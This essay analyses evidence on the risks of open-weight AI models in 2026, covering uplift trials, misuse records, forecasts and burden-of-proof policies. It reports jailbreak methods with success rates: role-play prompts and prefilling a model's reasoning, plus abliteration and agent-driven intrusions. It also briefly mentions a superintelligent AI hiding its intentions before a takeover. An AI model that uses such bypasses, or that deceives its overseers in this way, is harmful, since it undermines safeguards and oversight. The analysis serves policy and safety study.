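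The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a beginner gets from a model, though the gap may narrow as people get better at using AI. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that is typical, publishing a model's weights adds little to what a novice can already learn from hosted models.

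### How far the trials apply to open-weight models in 2026

Hong and colleagues used only closed-weight models, but with the external filters off, their participants were in much the same position as someone running a downloaded copy. The results also apply fairly well to open-weight models as of August 2025, because o3 was one of the models in the trial and OpenAI's modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 in biology, or somewhat worse.

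The upper limit of 2.62 is a finding about mid-2025 models and does not limit what later ones could do. Several generations of models have come out since o3 and Claude Opus 4, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are well ahead of the open-weight models of 2025, at least in hacking. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer of the mistakes that held their participants back on one of the core tasks. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models or compared an open-weight model with a closed one.

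### What the records of misuse contain

In September 2026 the British defence and security institute RUSI concluded that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed-weight models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* does not count cases. It draws its examples, including a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT, from reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all run closed models. Still, people who worry about open weights broadly accept RUSI's conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that some of the most disturbing examples came from agents using closed models.

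An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of model an attacker used. Over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to findings by the Israeli company Dream reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the use of AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The head of Taiwan's internet registry believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry, however, described a "hybrid approach" in which hackers used both conventional methods and agents. It reported no serious damage, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan*.

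The attackers used OpenClaw and Hermes, which are open-source agent programs. An agent program sends prompts to a model, which can be open or closed, and carries out the commands that come back. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the researchers could not determine which model powered the attack. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* confused agents with models, describing the system's eight sub-agents as eight open-source AI models. Unless somebody identifies the model, the attack is evidence about what AI agents can do but can't be counted as misuse of either an open-weight or a closed-weight model.

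A break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance raises the same problem. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) describes an intruder who was already inside the network and let Hermes search it without approving each command. The intruder supplied knowledge of the target, and the agent did the repetitive searching. Nothing in the recovered files shows data leaving the ministry. Hermes ran on the intruder's own server, so, as The Hacker News points out, no vendor was watching it and there was no account to ban. But if Hermes was sending requests to a hosted model, the company hosting that model could have seen them.

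In November 2026 the security company Acronis described a much clearer case of open-weight misuse in *BOSSAI*. A single operator directed 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and personal data. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, as did Chinese open models with their safeguards intact. The operator then ran abliterated models locally, but they were less effective, short of computing power and often made mistakes.

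SaferAI's calculations leave out the access multiplier on the assumption that determined users can jailbreak even the best closed models. This operator was determined but failed to do so, although Acronis thinks a forged letter of permission might have changed the result. Open weights let the operator continue with a worse model. We cannot tell from one case how many of the breaches would have happened with ordinary hacking tools.

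*Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a tracker that lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. These totals do not show how many of the tools were open-weight, or how many of the deaths would have occurred without AI.

### Who is in a position to notice

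A company that runs a closed-weight model can look for misuse in its own logs. Anthropic found a group using Claude for espionage this way, as described in its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2026 it disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the discovery was possible partly because Anthropic oversees the system. Nobody has such logs for a model running on a criminal's own computer, so misuse of closed models is more likely to be recorded (detection bias).

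A simple formula shows how much it matters. Let $r_C$ and $r_O$ be the numbers of recorded cases involving closed and open models, and $d_C$ and $d_O$ the chances that a real case of each kind gets recorded. The real ratio of open to closed cases is then

$$\frac{O}{C} = \frac{r_O}{r_C} \times \frac{d_C}{d_O}$$

Even if RUSI's finding about documented cases is correct, it doesn't show whether closed-weight or open-weight misuse is more common. Suppose the record has 80 closed-weight cases and 20 open-weight ones. If both kinds are equally easy to detect, closed-weight misuse is four times as common. But if investigators catch 40% of closed-weight cases and 5% of open-weight ones, the true totals are 200 closed-weight cases and 400 open-weight ones. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

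However, many users of open-weight models leave traces. RUSI estimates that renting enough hardware to run a leading open-weight model from July 2026 costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month, so a small-time criminal is more likely to use a smaller model or pay a hosting company. Hosting companies could look for misuse, but RUSI examined the published documents of five and found no description of a mandatory safety filter on all prompts and answers.

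Running agent programs can also leave a record of the accounts used. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia*, an October 2026 report by the security company VULONE, describes 66 operations that one operator ran with open-source agent software, 48 of which gained some access. The operator paid for models through six subscriptions and used another 16 registered identities to save money. VULONE considers the billing and identity records for these accounts the best lead for identifying the operator.

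### Two conclusions the record does not support

The small number of recorded attacks involving open-weight models suggests low risk only if investigators would probably have noticed such attacks. If each real case has a 5% chance of being recorded, 20 cases would all go unrecorded 36% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the probability that all 20 would go unrecorded is about one in a million.

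Even perfect detection does not help much in assessing the risk of rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening each year, 95% of years will pass without one, and the strongest open-weight models have been available for only a few months. Court cases add a further delay because, as *Guardrails Under Test* points out, they reflect what people did months or years earlier.

A lack of reports is more informative about harms that people would notice whatever model caused them. A mass-casualty attack would be noticed even if the attacker had used a private copy of a model, so the lack of frequent reports of such attacks is real evidence that they are not happening often. Some smaller harms are also visible. Researchers were able to measure computer-generated abuse images on forums, and trace most of them to an open-weight model, because the images circulated.

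The fact that nobody can watch how people use open-weight models doesn't show that the models are high-risk either, because unobserved use could be causing a lot of harm or none. By the same reasoning, Llama 2 and chemistry textbooks would be high-risk, since people also use them in private. To tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, an assessor needs evidence about what the model can do, what it costs to run, and how much it helps the people who use it.

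This misuse is also partly observable, since victims notice intrusions and investigators recover files. In the cases that have surfaced, the AI was often clumsy. Some of the BOSSAI agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their instructions. But investigators found the Thai intruder and VULONE's operator through servers that both had left open to the internet. A careful operator with better hardware would be missing from this sample, so the clumsiness is weak reassurance about more competent attackers.

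### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful trial would give one group only the internet, another a closed-weight model with its safeguards on, and a third an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the second and third groups would directly measure how much publishing the weights helps a novice. Roughly 300 people per group would be expensive, so researchers might get more information from each participant by planning to score intermediate steps, which Hong and colleagues did after their main result proved uninformative. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improve.

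For recorded attacks, investigators could start by reporting the same facts each time: the agent program, the model, whether its weights were open, who hosted it, whether anyone had modified it, and what the attacker did without the model. They should be allowed to answer "unknown", which would have kept the Taiwan attack from being counted as open-weight misuse. The record should also include defensive uses, because a count of attacks alone would miss their benefits. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading US models declined to help.

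Two overlapping lists of cases can give a rough estimate of how many go unrecorded. Suppose companies that respond to break-ins record 40 attacks involving open-weight models, researchers searching for exposed servers find 30, and six attacks are on both lists. The companies recorded six of the researchers' 30, or 20%. If they recorded the same share of all attacks, the total would be about 200. Careless attackers are more likely to end up on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher. Hosting companies could provide a third list, and testers could check how well each host detects misuse by staging attacks with the host's permission.

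The US government received similar advice in 2024 from NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended collecting evidence through standards, disclosures and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, while holding off on restrictions.

Committing to forecasts before an event can make later evidence easier to interpret. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) sets out nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. An attack that happened differently would count against them. A year without such an attack would count against a prediction only if that prediction included a time frame.

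## Telling an evaluation from a warning and from advocacy

Few people arguing about open weights in the summer of 2026 made claims as easy to check as the predictions by Casper, Kamachee and their colleagues. Executives, officials and journalists mixed test results with forecasts and policy demands, and readers have to separate these to judge how dangerous a model is.

### Three kinds of claim

An evaluation reports what happened when someone tested a model. A warning claims that a danger exists or is coming. Advocacy argues for a policy or other action. A reassurance, the claim that a danger is small or absent, needs the same checks as a warning.

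One document can combine evaluation, claims about risk, and advocacy. In *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported the model's benchmark scores, suggested that the alarm about open-weight hacking might exceed the threat, and ended by urging developers to keep releasing new models. A reader can accept the scores and reject the rest, so it makes more sense to judge each claim separately than the document as a whole.

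People who agree on a warning can want different policies. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had signed a letter against restricting open weights, and Anthropic had declined to sign it.

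### Six questions for any claim

1. Which model, and which version of it, does the claim concern?
2. What method produced the evidence?
3. What did the speaker compare the model with?
4. How uncertain is the result?
5. What result would have counted against the claim?
6. Does the recommendation follow from the finding, or does it need further premises?

A test of one model cannot refute a warning about a more capable one. When OpenAI's president warned about GLM-5.3, DeepLearning.AI responded with a reassuring article that cited the joint government test, in which Kimi K3 completed no exploits. But the same article reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 did later build complete exploits.

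The question about contrary results identifies claims that would have been the same whatever anyone found. If a company would call a model dangerous after a high score and "not yet proven safe" after a low one, we learn nothing about the score from the fact that it issued a warning.

Going from a finding to a recommendation takes further assumptions, which are easy to miss. In the earlier example, Heron solved 38 of 100 hacking tasks after hostile fine-tuning. Someone who concludes that the weights should stay private is also assuming that a score of 38 is dangerous, that attackers have no good substitute, and that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost. People who accept the score can still disagree about all three assumptions.

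Some claims are honest even though the people making them cannot answer all six questions. For example, a forecaster cannot name the version of a model that does not exist yet, but can still say what result would show that the forecast was wrong.

### Interest as a reason to check

Most of the people in this debate stand to gain or lose money. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of pursuing "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeats a claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban. The claim comes from a single anonymous source, and Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban.

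A company's interests are a poor guide even to what it will say. When the letter against restrictions appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest names missing from it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days. Both companies also publish open-weight models, so perhaps they had interests on each side. If so, their interests were equally consistent with signing and not signing, and explain little about why they signed.

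The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. If having an interest were enough to refute a claim, we could dismiss both sides' claims without learning anything about the models.

Knowing a source's interests helps a reader decide what to check. A company that wants a rival's model to seem dangerous may choose the test on which that model does the most damage, and a company that wants to sell chips may leave out cases where openness helped criminals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* mentions that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing. It also points out that abliterated models are already common, and that running a full-size one at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. These two objections are more useful because they don't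 depend on Anthropic's financial interests.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August. CBS News still reported "more than 70" in October. These counts differ mainly because the list grew. The total shows how widely companies support the letter, but it adds no evidence about risk, because every signatory signed the same text.

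The signatories of that letter concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety because more people can find and fix faults. They do not name a model, cite a test, or give a result that would change their minds. Their main support is an analogy with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The analogy is weakest on repairs, which their safety argument depends on. Maintainers of open-source software fix a flaw by publishing a repair that honest users want to install, but a criminal with a private copy of a model has no reason to install a safer version.

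The signatories could have offered better evidence, such as the use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach at Hugging Face, one of the original 25 signatories. Uren reports that OpenAI's agents had caused the breach, and that Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days. The closed models it tried first could not tell Hugging Face from an attacker. The case shows a real defensive benefit, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers do, or that only open weights could have helped. A closed-weight company can loosen restrictions for approved defenders, as OpenAI did in August.

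Some of the letter's recommendations need more evidence than others. Giving start-ups and researchers more computing power could be a good idea whether or not open weights are dangerous. Avoiding "premature restrictions" depends on knowing when a restriction stops being premature, which the signatories do not specify. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but do not demonstrate any benefits to weigh against those harms.

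Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He also argues against stopping American companies from using Chinese models, because the people likely to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks are mostly not legitimate American businesses, so such a ban would miss them. This is one of the better arguments on either side, and it does not need a test to support it.

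Amodei then objects to two claims, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories wrote that openness broadens defensive capability and "may" be an important path to safety, but they made neither claim in that form. CBS News simplified the disagreement further, reporting that Amodei disputed the claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop at all. Amodei had expressed uncertainty, saying that the opposite seems "at least as likely".

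He worries, for example, that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years, but he cites no test of this. He asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing".

Testing would answer only part of that, because a test before release can show what a model knows about viruses but not how fast a country can make and distribute a vaccine. Amodei also does not say what should happen to a model that does badly. If its developer could not make the published weights safe, mandatory testing might amount to a ban on that model, which is compatible with opposing a ban on all open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous for a similar reason, since the industry expects open-weight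 models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

His other two measures, tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), depend on the premise that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. This premise is at least testable, because a Chinese model that led the world after training on Chinese chips would count heavily against it.

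### A forecast nobody can score

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August that a model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. Brockman cited no test of the model, though its developer, Z.ai, had published its own scores. His only comparison was a general remark that recent open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier in hacking.

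Brockman's prediction gives a date for the model's release but not for its effects, and it gives no measure for "significantly accelerate", although The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* calls it specific and dated. He could have predicted, for example, that security companies would record twice as many break-ins using previously unknown flaws in the three months after the release as in the three months before, which people could have checked in December.

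The AI researcher Nathan Lambert tried to score warnings of this kind and found that his own reassurance had the same problem. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and should have said more exactly what "fine" meant.

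Black October does not settle the argument. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw, and often that a fix is coming, so a rise in disclosures can come from defenders working harder. Counting the rise in Brockman's favour would also require knowing how many of the flaws people found or exploited with GLM-5.3, rather than with a closed-weight model or no model.

Lambert collected some of the warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Wiblin's claim will prove false if a comparable model gets out and no disaster follows, but almost nothing could falsify Anthropic's claim, because the company wrote only that severe fallout was possible. Anthropic had also predicted that the capabilities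 would soon spread, and GLM-5.3 confirmed this for exploit-building within about five months. How severe the results will be is still unknown.

Lambert adds that what matters is how people hear a warning, whatever its exact words. That is a fair complaint about public communication but a bad way to judge the accuracy of forecasts, because it holds forecasters responsible for claims they did not make.

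Brockman's advice is sounder than his forecast. He tells companies to scan their own systems, clear their backlog of known flaws and review code before using it. Nearly all of this would be sensible even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. He names OpenAI's products throughout but says competitors' tools would also work. In his example, a public OpenAI model checked his personal website and found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of which he thought were not exploitable on their own. He does not compare this result with that of an ordinary security scanner, which might have found several of the same problems.

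### Findings that need further premises

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 does much better on the early questions. Fasano and colleagues name the model, run repeatable tests and compare the results with those of other models. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. A deceptive role-playing prompt got past its refusals 64% of the time, and writing the start of its private reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. After abliteration, it refused only 6% of requests.

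Fasano and colleagues describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Their results support the slightly narrower claim that its safeguards work on people who make no effort to evade them. The comparison with Claude models, which resisted the same attacks, also involves two different situations. Someone who runs a downloaded model can always write the opening of its reasoning, while a company that hosts a model can refuse to allow this. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging what releasing the weights adds to the risk than for judging which company trained its model better.

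The report's main warning is that these weak safeguards "significantly increase" the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. That is true only if attackers had no equally good alternative and are able to run GLM-5.3. The evidence that they had no such alternative is fairly good, because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the internal benchmark where GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Hardware costs would not stop a well-funded group. How much more harm attackers will do with the extra capability is a separate question, and Fasano and colleagues also say that the capability can help defenders.

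Several recommendations could be based on these findings, but they depend on very different premises. Telling software companies to fix flaws faster requires little more than believing the test results. Requiring an outside test before anyone publishes such weights also depends on having a tester who can finish in time and an authority that Z.ai, a Chinese company, would obey. The findings do not justify stopping American businesses from using GLM-5.3, for the reason Amodei gave in July.

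In September, Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, another Moonshot model. CBS News reports that the model then produced dangerous material on weapons and attacks, and generated instructions for a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. This result cannot substitute for a test of Kimi K3. It was also a jailbreak rather than a tampering evaluation, because Mindgard's researchers interfered with the instructions that govern how the model responds and did not change its weights.

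Open-weight models may be more vulnerable to manipulation, but this demonstration cannot show that they are, because it included no closed-weight model. CBS News presented it as part of the evidence for that claim, although Mindgard's founder himself calls jailbreaking common and relatively easy. The demonstration also gives no success rate, and it does not establish whether the dangerous instructions would have worked or what they added beyond a web search. A researcher at the company said that such an agent could "theoretically" create a swarm of self-improving agents, which is a warning about something the demonstration did not produce. Open weights specifically allow a user to do all this on a private machine without Moonshot knowing, but that was already true before the test.

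Mindgard says it told Moonshot about the demonstration and got no reply. The demonstration is a good reason for a company considering Kimi 2.6 for a product to test the model's safeguards, but it adds very little to the evidence a government would use to decide whether to restrict open weights.

### Binding force is a separate question

The quality of a claim's evidence is unrelated to whether anyone has to act on the claim. A measure is binding if someone must obey it. The table sorts cases from 2026 by both properties.

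| | Published test evidence | Little or no published test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not binding | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2; AISI's comparison of open and closed models | The July letter; Brockman's warning |
| Binding | | |

CAISI and AISI published detailed results that did not require developers to do anything. This does not make the measurements worse, because a company can ignore a test even when it is accurate.

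The lower cells are empty because no case clearly fits. The closest is the US government's decision to block foreign access to Claude Fable 5, after which Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, as described in the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). That decision was binding, but Fable 5 is a closed-weight model, and which column the case belongs in depends on what evidence the government had made public. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies would be "on the table", but a threat is not binding, and the complaint was that the companies had copied American models.

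A government can issue a binding restriction with very little published evidence. It may act on secret intelligence, a warning, or a guess, and its order has the same legal force in each case. So whether a model is restricted is not evidence of whether it is dangerous.

### What warnings are good for

If governments and companies acted only on published evaluations, they would often act late. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but CAISI and Anthropic did not publish their tests until the second half of September. A hospital that waited for those results before repairing its systems would have delayed the repairs by a month, and the weights were public for part of that time.

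Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A biologist who finds that a model gives correct advice on making a virus more infectious should not publish the advice, and an intelligence agency may be unable to reveal how it learned of a planned attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Even when the dangerous details must stay secret, a speaker can still name the model, describe the type of test, and let an independent expert with clearance check the result.

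And many precautions are cheap. The companies that signed the August warning asked organisations to secure critical infrastructure, which was worth doing anyway.

A company rarely faces consequences when its warning proves wrong, and in the meantime the warning may help it sell something. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns of fully autonomous attacks and, in the same announcement, introduces a new cybersecurity model. The product may well help with the danger, but OpenAI might have described the danger differently if it had nothing to sell.

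False alarms also make people less willing to listen, which can be unfair to careful forecasters. Someone who issues ten unrelated warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has about a 35% chance of seeing none do so. The forecaster would have made no mistake, but could only show that by having stated the 10% beforehand. If the forecaster had said only that each harm "could be severe", the public would see ten failures.

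Astral Codex Ten takes the worry about lost credibility further. Its author expects open-weight models to cause serious harm, but he would state that prediction without campaigning for early restrictions, because governments dislike preparing for threats and react strongly after the first disaster. In his view, campaigning early is worth the political damage only if waiting for a first, smaller harm would be too late. He thinks that is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of hacking, where billions of dollars in losses would lead to a ban long before the internet collapsed.

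Biological attacks are a harder case for him. He argues that AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill few people and governments would then act. He admits that attacks are so rare that none might happen in between. If AI takes six months to go from the first level to the second, and terrorists attempt one attack every two years on average, there is about a 78% chance that they attempt none in that time. If AI encourages them to attempt two a year, the chance falls to 37%, which is still high when the next attack could kill thousands.

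With hacking, it is also risky to wait for the first disaster before imposing a ban, because existing copies would stay in circulation. The plan works only if people can tolerate the damage those copies continue to do.

### When a warning justifies a test or a measure

A warning can justify one response and not another. Let $p$ be the chance that it is right, $L$ the harm if it is, $r$ the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the measure. On average the measure is worth taking if

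$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being right, and the model would cause $200 million in harm if it is. A $2 million campaign to repair vulnerable software would prevent 30% of the harm, for an average saving of $6 million, so the campaign is worth doing on the warning alone. Withholding the model would prevent all the harm, for an average saving of $20 million, but it would cost the people who would have used the model $50 million, so the warning does not justify withholding it.

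A test could change that. If a perfectly reliable test confirmed the warning, withholding the model would save $200 million at a cost of $50 million, a net gain of $150 million. That result has a one in ten chance, so the test is worth up to $15 million, leaving aside the repair campaign. Real tests are worth less because they can give wrong results, and a test that finishes after the weights are public is worth nothing for this decision.

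A warning should prompt a test when it concerns something a tester can examine and the result could arrive in time to change what somebody does. Z.ai's warning about its own model met both conditions. Axios reports that the company delayed releasing the weights to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Brockman's warning also concerned a particular model, and it came about two weeks before the planned release. A tester could check whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit, though Brockman's forecast about the "threat landscape" was too vague to test.

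A warning alone may justify a measure if waiting for evidence risks irreversible harm and the measure imposes little burden or is easy to reverse. Repairing software clearly meets this standard. A short delay before publishing weights often does, because the developer can still publish later. A permanent ban seldom does, because its burden grows each year and it reduces the pressure to find out whether the warning was right. A delay should therefore come with an end date, a named test, and a result that would extend it. If no result would extend the delay, the developer will publish the weights on schedule whatever the testers find.

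## Who must prove what before a release or a restriction

The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence and what happens if the evidence is missing. Even when a delay has an end date and a named test, someone must be responsible for running the test, and there must be a rule for what happens if nobody does. The lenient standard for Heron put most of the burden on people who wanted a restriction, while the strict standard put it on the developer.

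### Release unless there is confident evidence of harm

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts the burden on whoever wants a restriction. It has five premises:

1. Open models are easier to inspect, adapt and use privately than a hosted service.
2. If all the most capable models are closed, workers, small businesses and public agencies will depend on a few large companies, a condition the essayist calls "digital feudalism".
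3. Restrictions hurt open developers most, because a company that controls its model can more easily comply with licensing, export controls and liability rules.
4. The evidence of catastrophic harm is weak. As of August 2025, even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", and defences elsewhere, such as controls on dangerous materials, still worked.
5. An estimate of risk depends on how confident we are in it, as well as on how likely and how bad the harm is.

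The essayist concludes that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions are currently a greater danger than the models because they would harm innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models performed at more than 90% of the level of closed ones. That makes open models more useful, but they may also be nearly as good as closed models at hacking.

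The fourth premise has become less plausible for hacking, since GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits a year later. The fifth is weaker than it looks. If one expert is sure that the chance of disaster is 1%, and another thinks it could be anything from 0 to 2%, with an average of 1%, the expected loss from releasing the model today is the same for both. The second expert's low confidence is a reason to run a test, because that expert could learn more from it than the first could.

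The essay concedes that dangerous weights may be impossible to withdraw. It would have frontier developers, "if necessary", get a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and document the reasons for their decision. Developers would then have to supply evidence, but they would not have to prove that the model is safe.

American law might also put the burden on the government. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. US courts generally expect a government that licenses speech to justify doing so.

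### Release only with credible evidence of safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, put the burden of proof on the developer. They note that open weights have "no undo button" and that users can remove the safeguards. They expect future models to give motivated people with average expertise real help with tasks ranging from creating pathogens to launching automated cyberattacks. Nobody reliably tracks these abilities in advance, so society might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after people had misused it. They therefore do not treat the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

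They add that outsiders cannot verify companies' voluntary safety policies, and that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They conclude that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks.

This demand is limited, because the duty grows with the model's capability. Özcan and colleagues think open access may remain appropriate for most systems, and they do not ask anyone to withdraw existing models. For a frontier model above a safety threshold, they suggest letting vetted researchers download the model or letting people experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never exposes the weights. Vetted downloads still carry some risk, since one careless researcher could leak the weights publicly.

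Both camps cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The AI Frontiers essayist uses it to show that experts disagree and that the real-world effects on hacking and pandemics remain unclear. Özcan and colleagues cite it just before claiming a "broad consensus" that future models will significantly help attackers. The two readings are compatible because the first is about the evidence so far and the second is about models that did not yet exist. But a regulator can't determine from either reading what to do about a particular model that is ready for release.

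The main gap in *Beyond the Binary* is that it does not say how much evidence would count as credible. It leaves the thresholds to government institutes and recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments that link specific safety claims to their supporting evidence. Its evidence on benefits is also thin, as its authors admit. They found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on figures for open science and open-source software.

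### Monitor, then act when an indicator crosses a threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed NTIA, the telecommunications agency, to review large models with widely available weights. In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, rather than restricting the weights or accepting or promoting openness.

NTIA found the evidence on marginal risks and benefits insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Quoting only one of these findings can make the report appear to support or oppose restrictions.

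NTIA argued against restricting weights in the meantime. It said a ban would limit evidence gathering, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about models by working with them. It also thought that restrictions would burden open developers heavily and should therefore require "significant evidence of risk". Another chapter, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, adds that quantifying marginal risk would be extremely difficult even if we could perfectly predict future models' performance.

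NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act. For each risk, officials would keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for it, and a list of possible responses. The abilities of closed models would be one such indicator. NTIA called the time open models take to match those abilities the "policymaking runway" and thought restrictions could work best before that time ran out.

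Crossing a threshold would lead the government to "consider intervening", but would not automatically trigger a restriction. NTIA reserved intervention for cases where the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It also wanted officials to decide which models should undergo testing before anyone publishes their weights, and to make the results public where possible.

| | Permission by default | Evidence of safety first | Monitoring |
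|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome without evidence | Release | No open release of the most capable models | Release, while the government watches |
| Who supplies the evidence | Mainly whoever wants a restriction | The developer | The government, partly through audits |
| What changes the outcome | Confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce | Credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks | Indicators above their thresholds, and risks well above benefits |

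The AI Frontiers essayist, Özcan and colleagues, and NTIA would all accept some testing before release. They disagree about what should happen when a test result is missing or ambiguous.

The monitoring approach amounts to permission by default if nobody monitors, and NTIA acknowledged that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The approach also requires the government to notice a problem in closed models and respond before open-weight models catch up. Groups that sent NTIA estimates put the lag between closed and open-weight models at about six months to a year and a half. AISI's 2026 figure for hacking was four to seven months, and a government that takes longer than that will act after the weights are public.

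### What became of NTIA's plan

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his administration spent its first year dismantling the safety efforts it had inherited, then turned back towards oversight in 2026.

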